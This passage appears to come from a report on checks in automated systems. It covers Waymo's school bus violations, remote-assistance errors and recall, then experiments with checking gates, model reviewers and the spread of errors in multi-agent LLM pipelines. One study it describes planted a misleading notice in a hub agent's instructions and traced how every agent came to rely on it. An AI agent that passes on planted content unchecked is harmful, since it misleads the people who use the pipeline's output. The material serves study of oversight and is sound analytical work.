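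| Chance that signals are on, before asking | After one "No" | After two independent "No" replies |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% |

Only a car that began at 50% and received two replies falls below the 0.1% threshold. The second reply is also much less informative if the agents make the same errors. Suppose that half of an agent's mistakes come from a bad camera angle that misleads everyone who looks at it. Two "No" replies would then reduce the 50% only to about 1%.

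The extra evidence should therefore come from a source other than a second person looking at the same picture. The car could wait until its own cameras showed that the arms had folded, or until the bus drove away. The bus could also send a signal itself. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* page carries news of a HAAS Alert product that uses a transponder to let school bus fleets warn approaching drivers. Such a warning would not depend on the car's view or the agent's judgement, but it would help only with buses that carry the equipment, and the car could not treat the absence of a warning as permission to go.

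Waymo already has a rule of this general kind. Only its US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). That team may have handled a crash in Santa Monica on 23 January, when a Waymo car struck a child, who reported minor injuries. The NTSB found that an agent in Novi called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb, where it stayed until police arrived. In Austin, the agent only answered a question and the software did the driving, so Waymo can fairly call the reply advice, but it had the same effect as an instruction to move. The NTSB has not said whether the Austin agent belonged to the response team.

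### What waiting costs

Waymo, like Cruise, has had problems with stranded cars. During a blackout in San Francisco, hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles, School Bus Fleet reported. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo.

Requiring two replies would add to this. If agents are wrong 2% of the time, the share of harmless buses that hold the car up would rise from 2% to about 4%. The larger delays would come when many cars need help at once. If 700 cars asked 70 agents for help at the same moment, each agent would have ten questions to answer. At 30 seconds each, the last car would wait five minutes with one reply per car and ten minutes with two.

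These drawbacks are a reason to limit the rule to places where a wrong release could be very harmful, such as a stopped school bus or the scene of a collision. The rule suits a school bus well because the wait normally ends when the bus leaves. If the bus is empty and parked for the day, the software could ask a second agent after a minute or two. An ambulance stuck behind the car is a harder case because an agent would need some way to make the car pull aside without passing the bus.

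Waymo had tried to solve the problem of blocked traffic in its software, and that attempt produced an earlier set of school bus violations.

### From bus cameras to a recall

Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Its cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, widely deployed in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing.

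Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Much of the later evidence came from outside the company. Blad (2026) describes in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* how cameras on Austin's school buses recorded the violations and the school district reported them to police. The regulator opened its first inquiry on 17 October after a media report about a bus in Atlanta. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency wrote that earlier cases were likely because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

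Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal release schedule, and the cars received it between 5 and 17 November. The last update came eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, points out that most reports came from Austin because its buses have automatic cameras, while Atlanta relied on people noticing. Without a camera, a violation could easily leave no trace outside Waymo's own records.

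Before the recall, Austin ISD counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week, in its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). Five happened after Waymo assured the district in writing on 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars still running the old software, because the update did not reach every car until 17 November. In one of the five, a car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

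The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo declined, saying it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. The 12 January event fell inside those morning hours, so it would not have happened if Waymo had agreed. Agreeing would have meant losing about eight hours of service every school day. Koopman mentions less disruptive options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

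On 10 December Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the new software, so the recall did not change how they drove. But it committed Waymo to a stated defect and remedy, which the regulator could later check against what happened.

### Two different faults

The 12 January event does not match the defect in the recall. That defect made a car move off based on its own calculation that it was in the way, and Waymo's filing does not mention remote assistance. In January the car stayed stopped while four other vehicles passed, and moved only after the agent replied. On the published facts, the corrected software held the car at the bus as intended until the agent's wrong answer led it to move.

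The recall remedy stopped the software from prioritizing other vehicles' progress over staying stopped for a school bus. As Waymo describes it, the remedy did not limit the effect of a wrong answer from remote assistance. The same update included "other enhancements" around school buses that the filing does not list, so it is unclear whether the question to remote assistance was one of them.

The agent made the mistake, but Waymo designed the prompt and decided how much effect a reply could have. Retraining agents would not change the effect of a wrong "No". NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter sent 40 days before the event, had already asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped school bus. It also asked how the company changes the screen that its agents use. Waymo had until 20 January to answer.

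### The inquiry into the fix

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The query is not a finding that the fix failed.

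It is hard to tell how bad it is that most of the incidents came after the fix. The filing marks the total as confidential, according to *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an account of the document on Bot Mutiny, a small website. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period since has been much longer, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if it had halved the rate. The count may also mix causes, since it could include both violations that followed an agent's wrong answer and violations that the software produced by itself. If wrong answers account for many of the later incidents, a further change to the rule about priority vehicles would not prevent those.

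The figures are still evidence against Waymo's claim in December that its fixes were sufficient. Koopman wrote that two fixes had failed, but the recall remedy was the same November software, so it is probably fairer to count one. He also estimated, without showing his calculation, that Waymo's record at school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Waymo says that its cars do better than people and encounter school buses thousands of times a week. Neither has published the comparison that would settle the question, which requires the number of encounters for both Waymo's cars and human drivers.

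Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". That is the company's own claim, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation and report it. About eight months without a citation would be good evidence of improvement in Austin, where cameras on the buses record violations, even with the summer holidays in between, but it would be weak evidence in a city whose buses have no cameras.

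## Checks at each handoff or only at the end: a four-agent financial report

Each road accident happened once, so any claim about what an earlier check would have changed rests on a reconstruction. With a pipeline of language models, researchers can plant a known error and run the pipeline repeatedly with checks in different places. Prabhjot Singh and Bhushan Pawar did this in *The Hallucination Snowball*, using four models that together write a short financial report. They concluded that the timing of a check matters more than the method. Their results are good evidence that early checks can work, but weaker evidence that late checks fail, because the end check in the experiment could not correct anything.

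### One wrong number in four stages

The first model, the researcher, copies figures from American companies' filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission. It is the only one of the four models that is given the filings. The analyst calculates ratios and year-on-year changes from the researcher's notes. The writer turns the analysis into a report of 300 to 500 words, and the reviewer checks whether the report is internally consistent.

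The questions came from FinanceBench, which has 150 questions about real filings with answers from experts. Singh and Pawar dropped ten whose answers contained no numbers to alter, leaving 140. As soon as the researcher finished, a program altered two or three figures in its notes on each question, 346 in all. It raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. The program logged every change, so Singh and Pawar knew which figures were false.

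The paper uses a report on Boeing as an example. Suppose the researcher's notes give the company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates that costs rose 8.3% in a year. The writer reports that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chain disruptions. The reviewer has no filing to check the report against and approves it as "well-structured analysis with sound reasoning".

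By the example's numbers, the previous year's cost was about $65.7 billion, so the true figure was a fall of about 4%, and the report explains an increase that never happened. The example is only an illustration, and its 12.8% error is slightly smaller than any dollar error in the experiment.

Checking takes more work at each stage. Anyone with the filing can look up a number from the researcher's notes. To check the analyst's 8.3%, a person has to know which two amounts produced it. If the writer then keeps the percentage but drops the incorrect amount, a reader would have to question the report's whole account of rising costs to find the mistake.

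### How detection falls along the chain

In the first experiment, all four roles used the same small model, gpt-4o-mini, and two detectors examined the output of every stage. One was a stronger model, gpt-4o, which was told to act as a forensic auditor and flag suspicious claims but had no access to the true figures. The other was a number matcher, a deterministic check that runs fixed code and gives the same verdict on the same input. It compared the numbers in the text with the expert answers, the evidence from the filings, and the researcher's notes from before the program altered them.

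| Text examined | Found by model judge | Found by number matcher | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's notes | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Report after review | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

More than half of the decline in the model judge's detection came at the analyst's stage, where amounts turn into percentages. Detection hardly changed at the last stage because the reviewer changed little. In the final reports, neither detector caught 82 of the 346 false figures (23.7%). Singh and Pawar write that every false figure was detectable in the researcher's notes, but their breakdown lists seven that both detectors missed there and at least one detector caught later.

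The decline may come partly from errors becoming harder to see and partly from errors disappearing, since a short report has no room for every number. In a later run of the pipeline with no checks, 92.2% of the false figures were still in the analyst's text but only 65.9% were in the writer's. If omitted figures count as missed, much of the fall at the writer's stage could come from numbers the writer left out. Omission matters less at the analyst's stage, where nearly all the figures were still present but the matcher's detection rate fell by 19 points. That drop is therefore the better evidence that errors become harder to find, although the two runs used different models.

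A second experiment gave the researcher's notes to four other models with the same auditing task. Detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. The models caught 71% to 98% of the false percentages, which often looked absurd, but only 49% to 86% of the false dollar amounts. A large company's costs could easily be 15% higher than they are, so a model can't find such an error by reasoning if it can't look at the filing. Singh and Pawar call this limit structural. But none of the five models had the filing, and their detection rates still varied widely, which suggests that the model's ability matters too. Singh and Pawar estimate that the best model would find only 60% to 65% of errors in the final report, but they did not measure this. They applied gpt-4o's decline to the best model's result.

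### Three arrangements of the same check

The third experiment compared no check, an end check, and a gate at every handoff. All the agents now ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the checks used number matching instead of a model. The end check examined the finished report. The three gates examined the notes, the analysis and the draft. When a number failed, the gate attached a corrected value and an instruction for the next agent to use it.

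| Result | No check | End check only | Gate at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures surviving in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| False figures counted as corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Of the 346 figures compared with and without gates, 163 survived only in the unchecked pipeline and nine survived only in the gated one, a difference far too large to be chance. The appendix swaps these two labels, but the totals fit only this reading. The gates added about 0.9 seconds to each run and made no calls to a language model.

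These results depend on the gates having, in effect, been given the answers. Singh and Pawar describe the gates as matching figures against reference values. In the first experiment, the matcher's references included the researcher's notes from before the program altered them. The paper does not list the gates' references separately, but the code was of the same kind. No working pipeline has a correct copy of its own mistaken notes. The end check used the same matcher, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but 16.2% is not an estimate of what gates would achieve on real errors.

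A gate in a working pipeline would have to find the right line in the filing on its own. That might be easy for a cost figure, though the code could pick the wrong year's column or a different cost line. In the warranty pipeline, the gate would have to read the date on a receipt, which is the task the extractor got wrong.

The experiment also favours the first gate because every error entered before it. If the analyst divides by the wrong year's cost, the first gate has already run and cannot catch the error. Singh and Pawar advise spending on the first gate before any other, which is sensible when most errors come from the first stage. A builder has to find out where errors start before following this advice.

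### Timing, or the power to correct

Singh and Pawar say that placement is the only difference between the gates and the end check in their design, but the experiment also changed whether any agent could act on the result. The gates had agents downstream that could act on the corrections. The end check ran after the last agent and nobody received its verdict, so it could detect errors but not change the report.

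The end check altered nothing, so its 2.3-point improvement over no check cannot be an effect of checking. It probably reflects ordinary variation between runs. The end check's poor result followed from the setup, because nobody received its findings.

A fairer comparison would use an end check that sends the report back with the errors marked. In the first experiment, the matcher found 67.1% of the false figures in the final reports. If an end check did as well on the figures that survived to the end of the unchecked pipeline, and the writer repaired every one it found, about 20% of the planted figures would remain, close to the 16.2% for the gates. This estimate mixes results from two different models and assumes perfect repairs, so it could easily be wrong by ten points either way. Still, it shows that the 42-point gap between the gates and the end check may be mostly due to whether errors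 were corrected.

Repairs take more work downstream, which is still a good reason to prefer the early gate. In the Boeing example, replacing $71.2 billion with $63.1 billion in the finished report leaves the 8.3% figure and the reference to supply chain disruptions in place. The analyst has to recalculate, the writer rewrite, and the reviewer reread. At the first handoff, the same repair changes one number before anything depends on it.

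The survival rates may understate this damage. Singh and Pawar appear to count a false figure as surviving when the text contains the planted number or one within 2% of it. A report that dropped the $71.2 billion but kept the 8.3% rise would count as free of that error. All three arrangements probably did somewhat worse than the table suggests.

### Figures removed and never replaced

Gates flagged 266 of the 346 false figures. In 87 of those cases, about a third, the false figure disappeared but the next agent did not replace it with the true one, which left a gap in the report. If no figure counts as both surviving and corrected, then 12.7% of the planted figures were missing from the unchecked reports and 29.8% from the gated ones. The gates reduced survival by 44.5 points, about 27 from figures being corrected and 17 from figures going missing.

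Whether a gap is better than a false number depends on the reader. An investor who sees no cost figure may look for it, while one who sees $71.2 billion has no reason to. But a report with a missing number can also mislead if the writer draws a conclusion from the remaining figures. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value directly into the next agent's working text instead of attaching a note about it. This seems likely to help, though they did not test it. If the reference is a document, the gate would also need to pass on the relevant passage.

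Singh and Pawar blame the gaps for most of the drop in quality, from 4.44 with the end check to 3.93 with the gates. The scorer judged only whether a report was internally consistent and had no access to the true figures, so a coherent report about an invented cost increase could outscore an accurate one with a gap. They expect a better measure to reverse the ranking.

The drop is also less certain than it looks. The paper's figure of 0.51 compares the gated reports with those from the pipeline with the end check, which scored 4.44. The pipeline with no check scored 4.16, although the end check changed nothing in the reports and the two pipelines should have produced equally good ones. The gated reports scored 0.23 below the unchecked ones, which is less than the 0.28 difference between those two pipelines. The gates may therefore have reduced quality slightly or hardly at all.

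Only one of the 266 flags was a false rejection. That is a share of the flags, whereas the false-rejection rate in Dastidar's formula is a share of the correct work. A gate that has the answers is unlikely to reject a correct number, but one that must find the answers itself would probably reject correct numbers more often.

### Multiplying the gates' escape rates

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for predicting the share of errors that survive. It multiplies the shares of planted errors that each gate failed to flag (24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%), which gives 10.6%. The measured survival rate was 16.2%, and they attribute the gap to numbers that changed format, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B".

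The multiplication gives the chance that an error gets past all three gates if the gates miss errors independently. In the experiment, the gates flagged 76.9% of the errors at least once, so 23.1% escaped every gate, more than twice the prediction. A smaller share, 16.2%, reached the final report because the writer leaves out many numbers, whether they are true or false. If the errors that escaped all three gates had survived at the unchecked rate of 60.7%, about 14% of all errors would have reached the report, which is close to the measured share.

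The gates mostly missed the same errors. The first gate missed 85, and the other two together found only five of them. If the second gate's misses had been independent of the first's, it alone would have found about 44. This is probably because all three gates ran the same code with the same references, so a number in a form that the code could not match got past all of them. For example, the logs sometimes recorded 71200 where the text had $71.2 billion.

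The third gate's 89.3% is also not a true escape rate, because it is a share of all 346 planted errors, including those already gone from the text when the gate ran. Only 24.6% of the planted figures were still in the writer's draft. Dividing by the errors present gives a lower escape rate, assuming that a gate flags only figures that are in the text.

| Gate | Planted figures still in the text | Flagged, as a share of all 346 | Flagged, as a share of those present |
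|---|---|---|---|
| After the researcher | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| After the analyst | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| After the writer | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

By this count, the second gate did almost as well as the first, and detection dropped sharply only at the third, after the writer. The corrected rates make the formula fit worse. Multiplying escape rates of 22%, 26% and 57% predicts that about 3% of errors escape all three gates, but the measured share was 23.1%. Most of the formula's error therefore comes from assuming that the gates miss errors independently.

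The same numbers raise a doubt about the advice to rely on the first gate. It flagged 75.4% of the planted figures, yet 70.2% were still in the analyst's text afterwards, so at least 45% of all the planted figures must have been flagged and then repeated. The analyst may have repeated them beside the correction or ignored the note. The share fell to 24.6% only after the second gate. That gate found almost no new errors, but its repeated warning may have got many of the already flagged figures removed. Singh and Pawar did not run the pipeline with the first gate alone, which would show how much the later gates add.

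A better prediction would start from how each agent reacts to a wrong input. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) does this by measuring each agent's response to errors and combining the responses into a model based on how the agents are connected. Its results support using the model to predict which systems spread errors more, a more modest aim than predicting a survival rate.

### The claim that unchecked agents amplify errors 17 times

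A much larger study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), seems to show an even bigger effect of checking. It tested five ways of organising agents on six benchmarks, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 combinations. One was a single agent. In the independent arrangement, several agents worked in parallel and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralised one, an orchestrator agent divided up the work and checked the results. In the decentralised one, agents debated with one another, and the hybrid added some of that debate to an orchestrator. None of these is a chain like the financial pipeline, so the study is better evidence about the value of a central checker than about long sequences of stages.

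Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, while central checking limited the amplification to 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agent failed 53.4% of its tasks, and a system that failed every task would fail less than twice as often.

The 17.2 is a trace-level measure. It estimates how much extra computation results from coordination failures between agents, using counts of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) in each run's logs. The simpler task-level measure divides the failure rate of a multi-agent system by that of a single agent, so a value of 1.2 means that the system fails 20% more often than the single agent.

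| Arrangement | Trace-level amplification | Tasks solved | Task-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The last column is calculated from the average success rates. Kim and colleagues give a task-level range of about 1.1 to 1.3, which is somewhat higher but of the same order. At task level, central checking reduced the failure rate from 63.0% to 53.7%. This is a useful reduction of about 15%, but the trace-level figures differ by a factor of almost four. The orchestrator also divided up the tasks, so checking cannot account for the whole 15%.

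Kim and colleagues then tried to predict success from the properties of each system. After accounting for the other properties, they found that trace-level amplification had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.658), but did in combination with how well a single agent performs on the task. However, the analysis used one fixed amplification value for each arrangement across all six benchmarks. With only five values, it is hard to separate amplification from other differences between the arrangements. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) raises a related objection, that Kim and colleagues' model does not separate task size from architecture.

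Central checking reduced some kinds of error. Agents under an orchestrator contradicted themselves in 9.1% of cases, against 12.3% to 18.7% for the baseline, and left out earlier context in 8.3%, against 15.8% to 25.2%. They solved no more tasks overall than a single agent and needed 27.7 turns of reasoning on average, against 7.2. On financial analysis they succeeded 63.1% of the time, against 34.9% for a single agent. But the independent agents, whose work was not checked, also improved on the single agent by 57% on these tasks. Most of the gain on financial tasks probably came from several agents researching different parts of the question at once.

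A mistake at a central checker can also reach every agent. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in systems with an agent at the hub. When the notice started at the hub, every agent came to rely on it. When it started with a worker, it reached 9.7% of agents in one system and 15.9% in another. The hub filtered what the workers sent, but nothing filtered the hub's own messages as effectively. Reviewer roles did not reliably stop the spread either. In a wider test of six frameworks, some with reviewers or quality-assurance agents, the notice reached every agent in five. Xie and colleagues put the notice in an agent's standing instructions, which models tend to trust, so an ordinary mistake in a message might spread less.

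### Structured handoffs

The four financial agents passed one another plain prose without references to the filings. Singh and Pawar did not test structured handoffs, in which each stage fills in named fields. The researcher's record for Boeing could hold the item, amount, currency, year and filing page. The analyst's record could hold the 8.3% and the two amounts used to calculate it. A check after the writer could then trace the percentage to those amounts and the amounts to the filing page, which might prevent much of the loss of detectability.

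Most structured handoffs use JSON, a text format of named fields that programs can read. *BatchDAG* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about company data in several steps, using 12 questions, once with JSON between the steps and once with prose summaries. Answers averaged 14.9 unsupported claims with prose and 10.9 with JSON. The paper calls this 27% more with prose, but it is 37% more, and JSON had 27% fewer. Prose also needed 56% more model calls, because later steps had to rederive information lost in the summaries. On overall quality, JSON did better on three questions and tied on nine. The result is promising, but the test was very small and the difference in unsupported claims was not statistically significant (p = 0.107).

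Structure can also make things worse if the model cannot produce it reliably. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model wrote malformed JSON 30% to 40% of the time while solving programming problems. The software passed the broken text along as if it were prose, and the next agent received fragments without the original question. Numbered steps in plain language worked much better. The paper recommends avoiding JSON with models below 10 billion parameters. Builders using larger models still need to decide what happens when a record does not parse, and stopping the pipeline would be a safe default.

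The fields in a message between agents matter more than its format. *LDP* (2026) finds that wrapping the same text in JSON saved only 7% of the tokens, while using purpose-made fields for the task, the instruction and the expected output saved 37%, with no significant change in quality. The maths pipelines of Bu and colleagues also improved because of what a stage wrote down rather than how it laid it out. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) puts facts, boundary markers and local context in separate fields, so that a receiving agent can find more than the bare fact. It compares this form with a fixed template, an instruction to preserve the markers, and two kinds of free summary.

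A valid record can still be wrong, since the false $71.2 billion fits a field for dollar amounts as well as the true figure does. *Maat* (2026) distinguishes a well-formed message from one that obeys the rules of the business, such as those in a price list or an insurance contract. To learn what structure adds, an experiment has to vary the format and the checking separately. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) does this by comparing three pipelines. The first passes free text, the second passes JSON with no check, and the third passes JSON to a model checker, which allows one repair and then makes the system abstain if the problem remains. Singh and Pawar's experiment would have been easier to interpret with a similar extra arm, in which the end check could also ask for a repair.

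Evidence attached to a handoff can also mislead. When *LDP* attached accurate information about an answer's source and the agent's confidence, decisions were about as good as without it. When it falsely set one agent's confidence to 0.99 and marked its answer as verified, the quality score fell from 7.65 to 6.85, because the agent combining the answers gave that one too much weight. If the researcher invents a page number for the $71.2 billion, the analyst may trust the figure more than if it had no page number. The source field should therefore hold something that code can test, such as a page number and the exact line of the filing, and the gate should open the page and look for the line before passing the figure on.

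## One model reviewing another model's work

A program can look for a line in a filing, but it can't easily judge whether a letter explains a refusal properly or whether an argument's conclusion follows. For checks like these, many builders use a second language model, or a second call to the same one.

### The review loop

An executor model produces an answer. A reviewer model reads the task and the answer, then accepts the answer or rejects it with a written critique. An accepted answer goes to the next stage, but if the answer is rejected, the executor receives the critique and writes a revision. Some pipelines send the revision to the reviewer again, up to a fixed number of rounds, and others pass it on unchecked.

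The loop depends on three separate abilities. The reviewer has to detect errors and accept correct work, and the drafter has to be able to fix what the reviewer rejects. A reviewer that rejected every warranty letter would catch every wrong date, but it would be useless because it would also reject every correct letter. Even if it rejected only the wrong letters, the review would achieve little if the drafter had no access to the receipt and replaced one wrong date with another.

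Early research on self-review gave mixed results. In 2023 Madaan and colleagues reported gains from Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output. Huang and colleagues then found that when models corrected their own reasoning without outside feedback, their answers did not improve and often got worse. In 2024 Tyen and colleagues found that models were poor at finding mistakes in reasoning but could reliably fix them once they knew where they were. Those models are long out of date, and newer experiments suggest that models have more trouble fixing mistakes.

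*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) measured what happens when a model changes an answer, either after reviewing its own work or while debating with two other agents. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, the new answer was wrong 53% to 94% of the time. Most of these errors did no extra harm because the original answer was also wrong. The paper reports that under 2% of all changes started from a correct answer. That is hard to reconcile with one small model's drop in accuracy from 42% to 33% during a debate, unless unreadable answers account for much of the drop.

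### A pilot with 100 maths problems

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, September 2026) reports a small experiment that varied only the reviewer. The executor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted 100 olympiad problems once each and got 52 right. Three reviewers then read the same 100 solutions without seeing the correct answers. They were the executor model itself, gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized model from a different family, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. After a rejection, the executor revised its solution once. Every answer was a number, so a program could mark it.

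| Result | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 48 | 41 (85%) | 27 (56%) | 2 (4%) |
| Correct answers rejected, out of 52 | 18 (35%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| Wrong answers repaired | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Correct answers made wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answers at the end, out of 100 | 58 | 64 | 52 |

Recall, the share of wrong answers that a reviewer rejects, equals one minus the escape rate. Self-review had the highest recall, at 0.85, but its gain of six correct answers could be chance (p = 0.146). The gain of 12 with gpt-oss-20b is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0005). The difference between their totals of 58 and 64 correct answers is not significant either, so the pilot does not establish that a reviewer from another family leads to better final answers. The evidence for a difference in false rejections is much stronger. Self-review rejected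 17 correct answers that gpt-oss-20b accepted, and gpt-oss-20b rejected none that self-review accepted.

Self-review caught more errors but did not lead to more repairs. Of the 41 wrong answers it rejected, the executor fixed nine, left nine unchanged, and replaced 23 with a different wrong answer. Some detailed critiques were mistaken. In one problem, the reviewer objected to the correct answer, 17, by citing a theorem about triangles that did not support its point, and the executor changed the answer to 7. The weak reviewer erred in the other direction, approving an answer of 6 when the correct one was 133 and confidently restating the faulty reasoning. It roughly doubled the text the models processed without changing any answers.

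### When the reviewer rejects a correct answer

Only three of self-review's 18 false rejections led the executor to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In the other 15 cases, the executor returned the same correct number despite the critique. Tanveer calls this revision inertia and argues that it can make a bad reviewer look safe. Each problem has only one correct number, so any change to a correct answer makes it wrong. If the executor had changed all 18 answers and still made the same nine repairs, it would have finished with 43 correct answers, compared with 52 without review.

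The executor was probably not just ignoring critiques, though. After a rejection, it kept 83% of its correct answers (15 of 18) but only 22% of its wrong ones (9 of 41). It may have solved each problem again and got the same result on the problems it could do reliably. In that case, its ability to redo the work protected its correct answers.

Many stages don't have that ability. If a reviewer wrongly objects to a correct purchase date, the drafter in the warranty pipeline has no receipt to check and no reason to refuse the change. An executor told to apply every correction would make the change too. A builder could let the executor answer a critique with evidence instead of obeying it, and could track how often a rejection leads the executor to change correct work. A low rate could mean that the reviewer is good, or only that the executor rarely changes its answers.

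The pilot covers one executor, one set of instructions and one round of revision. The reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so they may have rejected some for missing steps. A usage limit cut off 16% of the reviews by gpt-oss-20b, and Tanveer counted those as acceptances. Counting them this way lowers the model's measured recall but could also have hidden some false rejections. Since gpt-oss-20b differs from the executor in both ability and family, the pilot cannot separate the effects of the two.

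### What the pipeline does with a rejection

The choice of reviewer depends on where rejected work goes. If the rejected answers in the pilot had gone to a person instead of back to the executor, self-review would have sent 59 answers, 18 of them correct, and let seven wrong ones through. The gpt-oss-20b reviewer would have sent 28, one of them correct, and let 21 wrong ones through. If errors would do serious harm and the person has time, self-review is the better filter here, even though it did worse in the loop. But the person may start to skim if nearly a third of the cases turn out to be fine.

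A pipeline can also discard each rejected answer and generate a new one until the reviewer accepts. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) uses this arrangement to define verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. In Tanveer's pilot, 34 of the 41 answers that self-review accepted were correct (83%), against 51 of the 72 that gpt-oss-20b accepted (71%). The gain is 31 points for self-review and 19 for gpt-oss-20b. The measure assumes unlimited new attempts, so a false rejection only adds time. The real gains would be smaller because the executor would keep getting some of the problems wrong.

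Lu and colleagues tested 37 open models on nine kinds of task. On average, self-review gave the smallest gain and review by a model from a different family gave the largest. A model accepted another's mistakes more often when their solutions were more alike. For the strongest models, an extra round of self-review added almost nothing, perhaps because they already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family but in only 1% to 2% of those from two older families. Tanveer's self-reviewer is an exception to the average because it accepted few of its own mistakes. A builder therefore has to measure the particular reviewer rather than rely on a general rule.

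### A new conversation or a different model

A model can review its work in the conversation that produced it, where it can still see its earlier reasoning, or in a new conversation that contains only the finished work. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026, revised October 2026) compared both with review by a different model. The study used 30 Korean texts: ten pieces of Python code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, according to Song's logs, and planted five errors in each, 150 in all.

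Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors a review finds with the share of its reported errors that match a planted one.

| Reviewer | F1 |
|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | 27.1% |
| Same model, second review in that conversation | 21.7% |
| Same model, new conversation | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.0% |

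The reviewers in the last four rows saw the text but not the request behind it. Only the second review in the same conversation differed significantly from review in a new conversation, and it was worse. For a single review, neither a new conversation nor a different model was clearly better than self-review in the same conversation, although a study of this size could easily miss a modest difference.

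A same-model review in a new conversation paired with a review by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two same-model reviews found 64 (42.7%), a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.006). But the mixed pair was only about four percentage points ahead of two GPT-5.4 reviews, a difference that could be chance. Its advantage over the same-model pair may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found by only 1.3 percentage points.

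A different model also raises false alarms of its own. In 136 of the 1,995 false alarms from the other models, the reviewer flagged a feature or tool as nonexistent, possibly because it was missing from the reviewer's training data. The kind of text also seemed to matter. On tutorials, every arrangement with a different model scored higher than every arrangement with the same model, but on code, the same model in a new conversation scored highest, at 40.7%. Song did not test these differences for significance.

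The data have serious weaknesses. Song, the sole author, discarded one run after finding its results written into the script that produced the files, and could not check the other same-model records against raw output. Software matched each reported error to the planted ones partly by Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 same-model reviews in the first run were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors they found and exaggerated the mixed pair's advantage. The software also counted a correct report of an unplanted error as a false alarm.

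### Whether models accept their own mistakes

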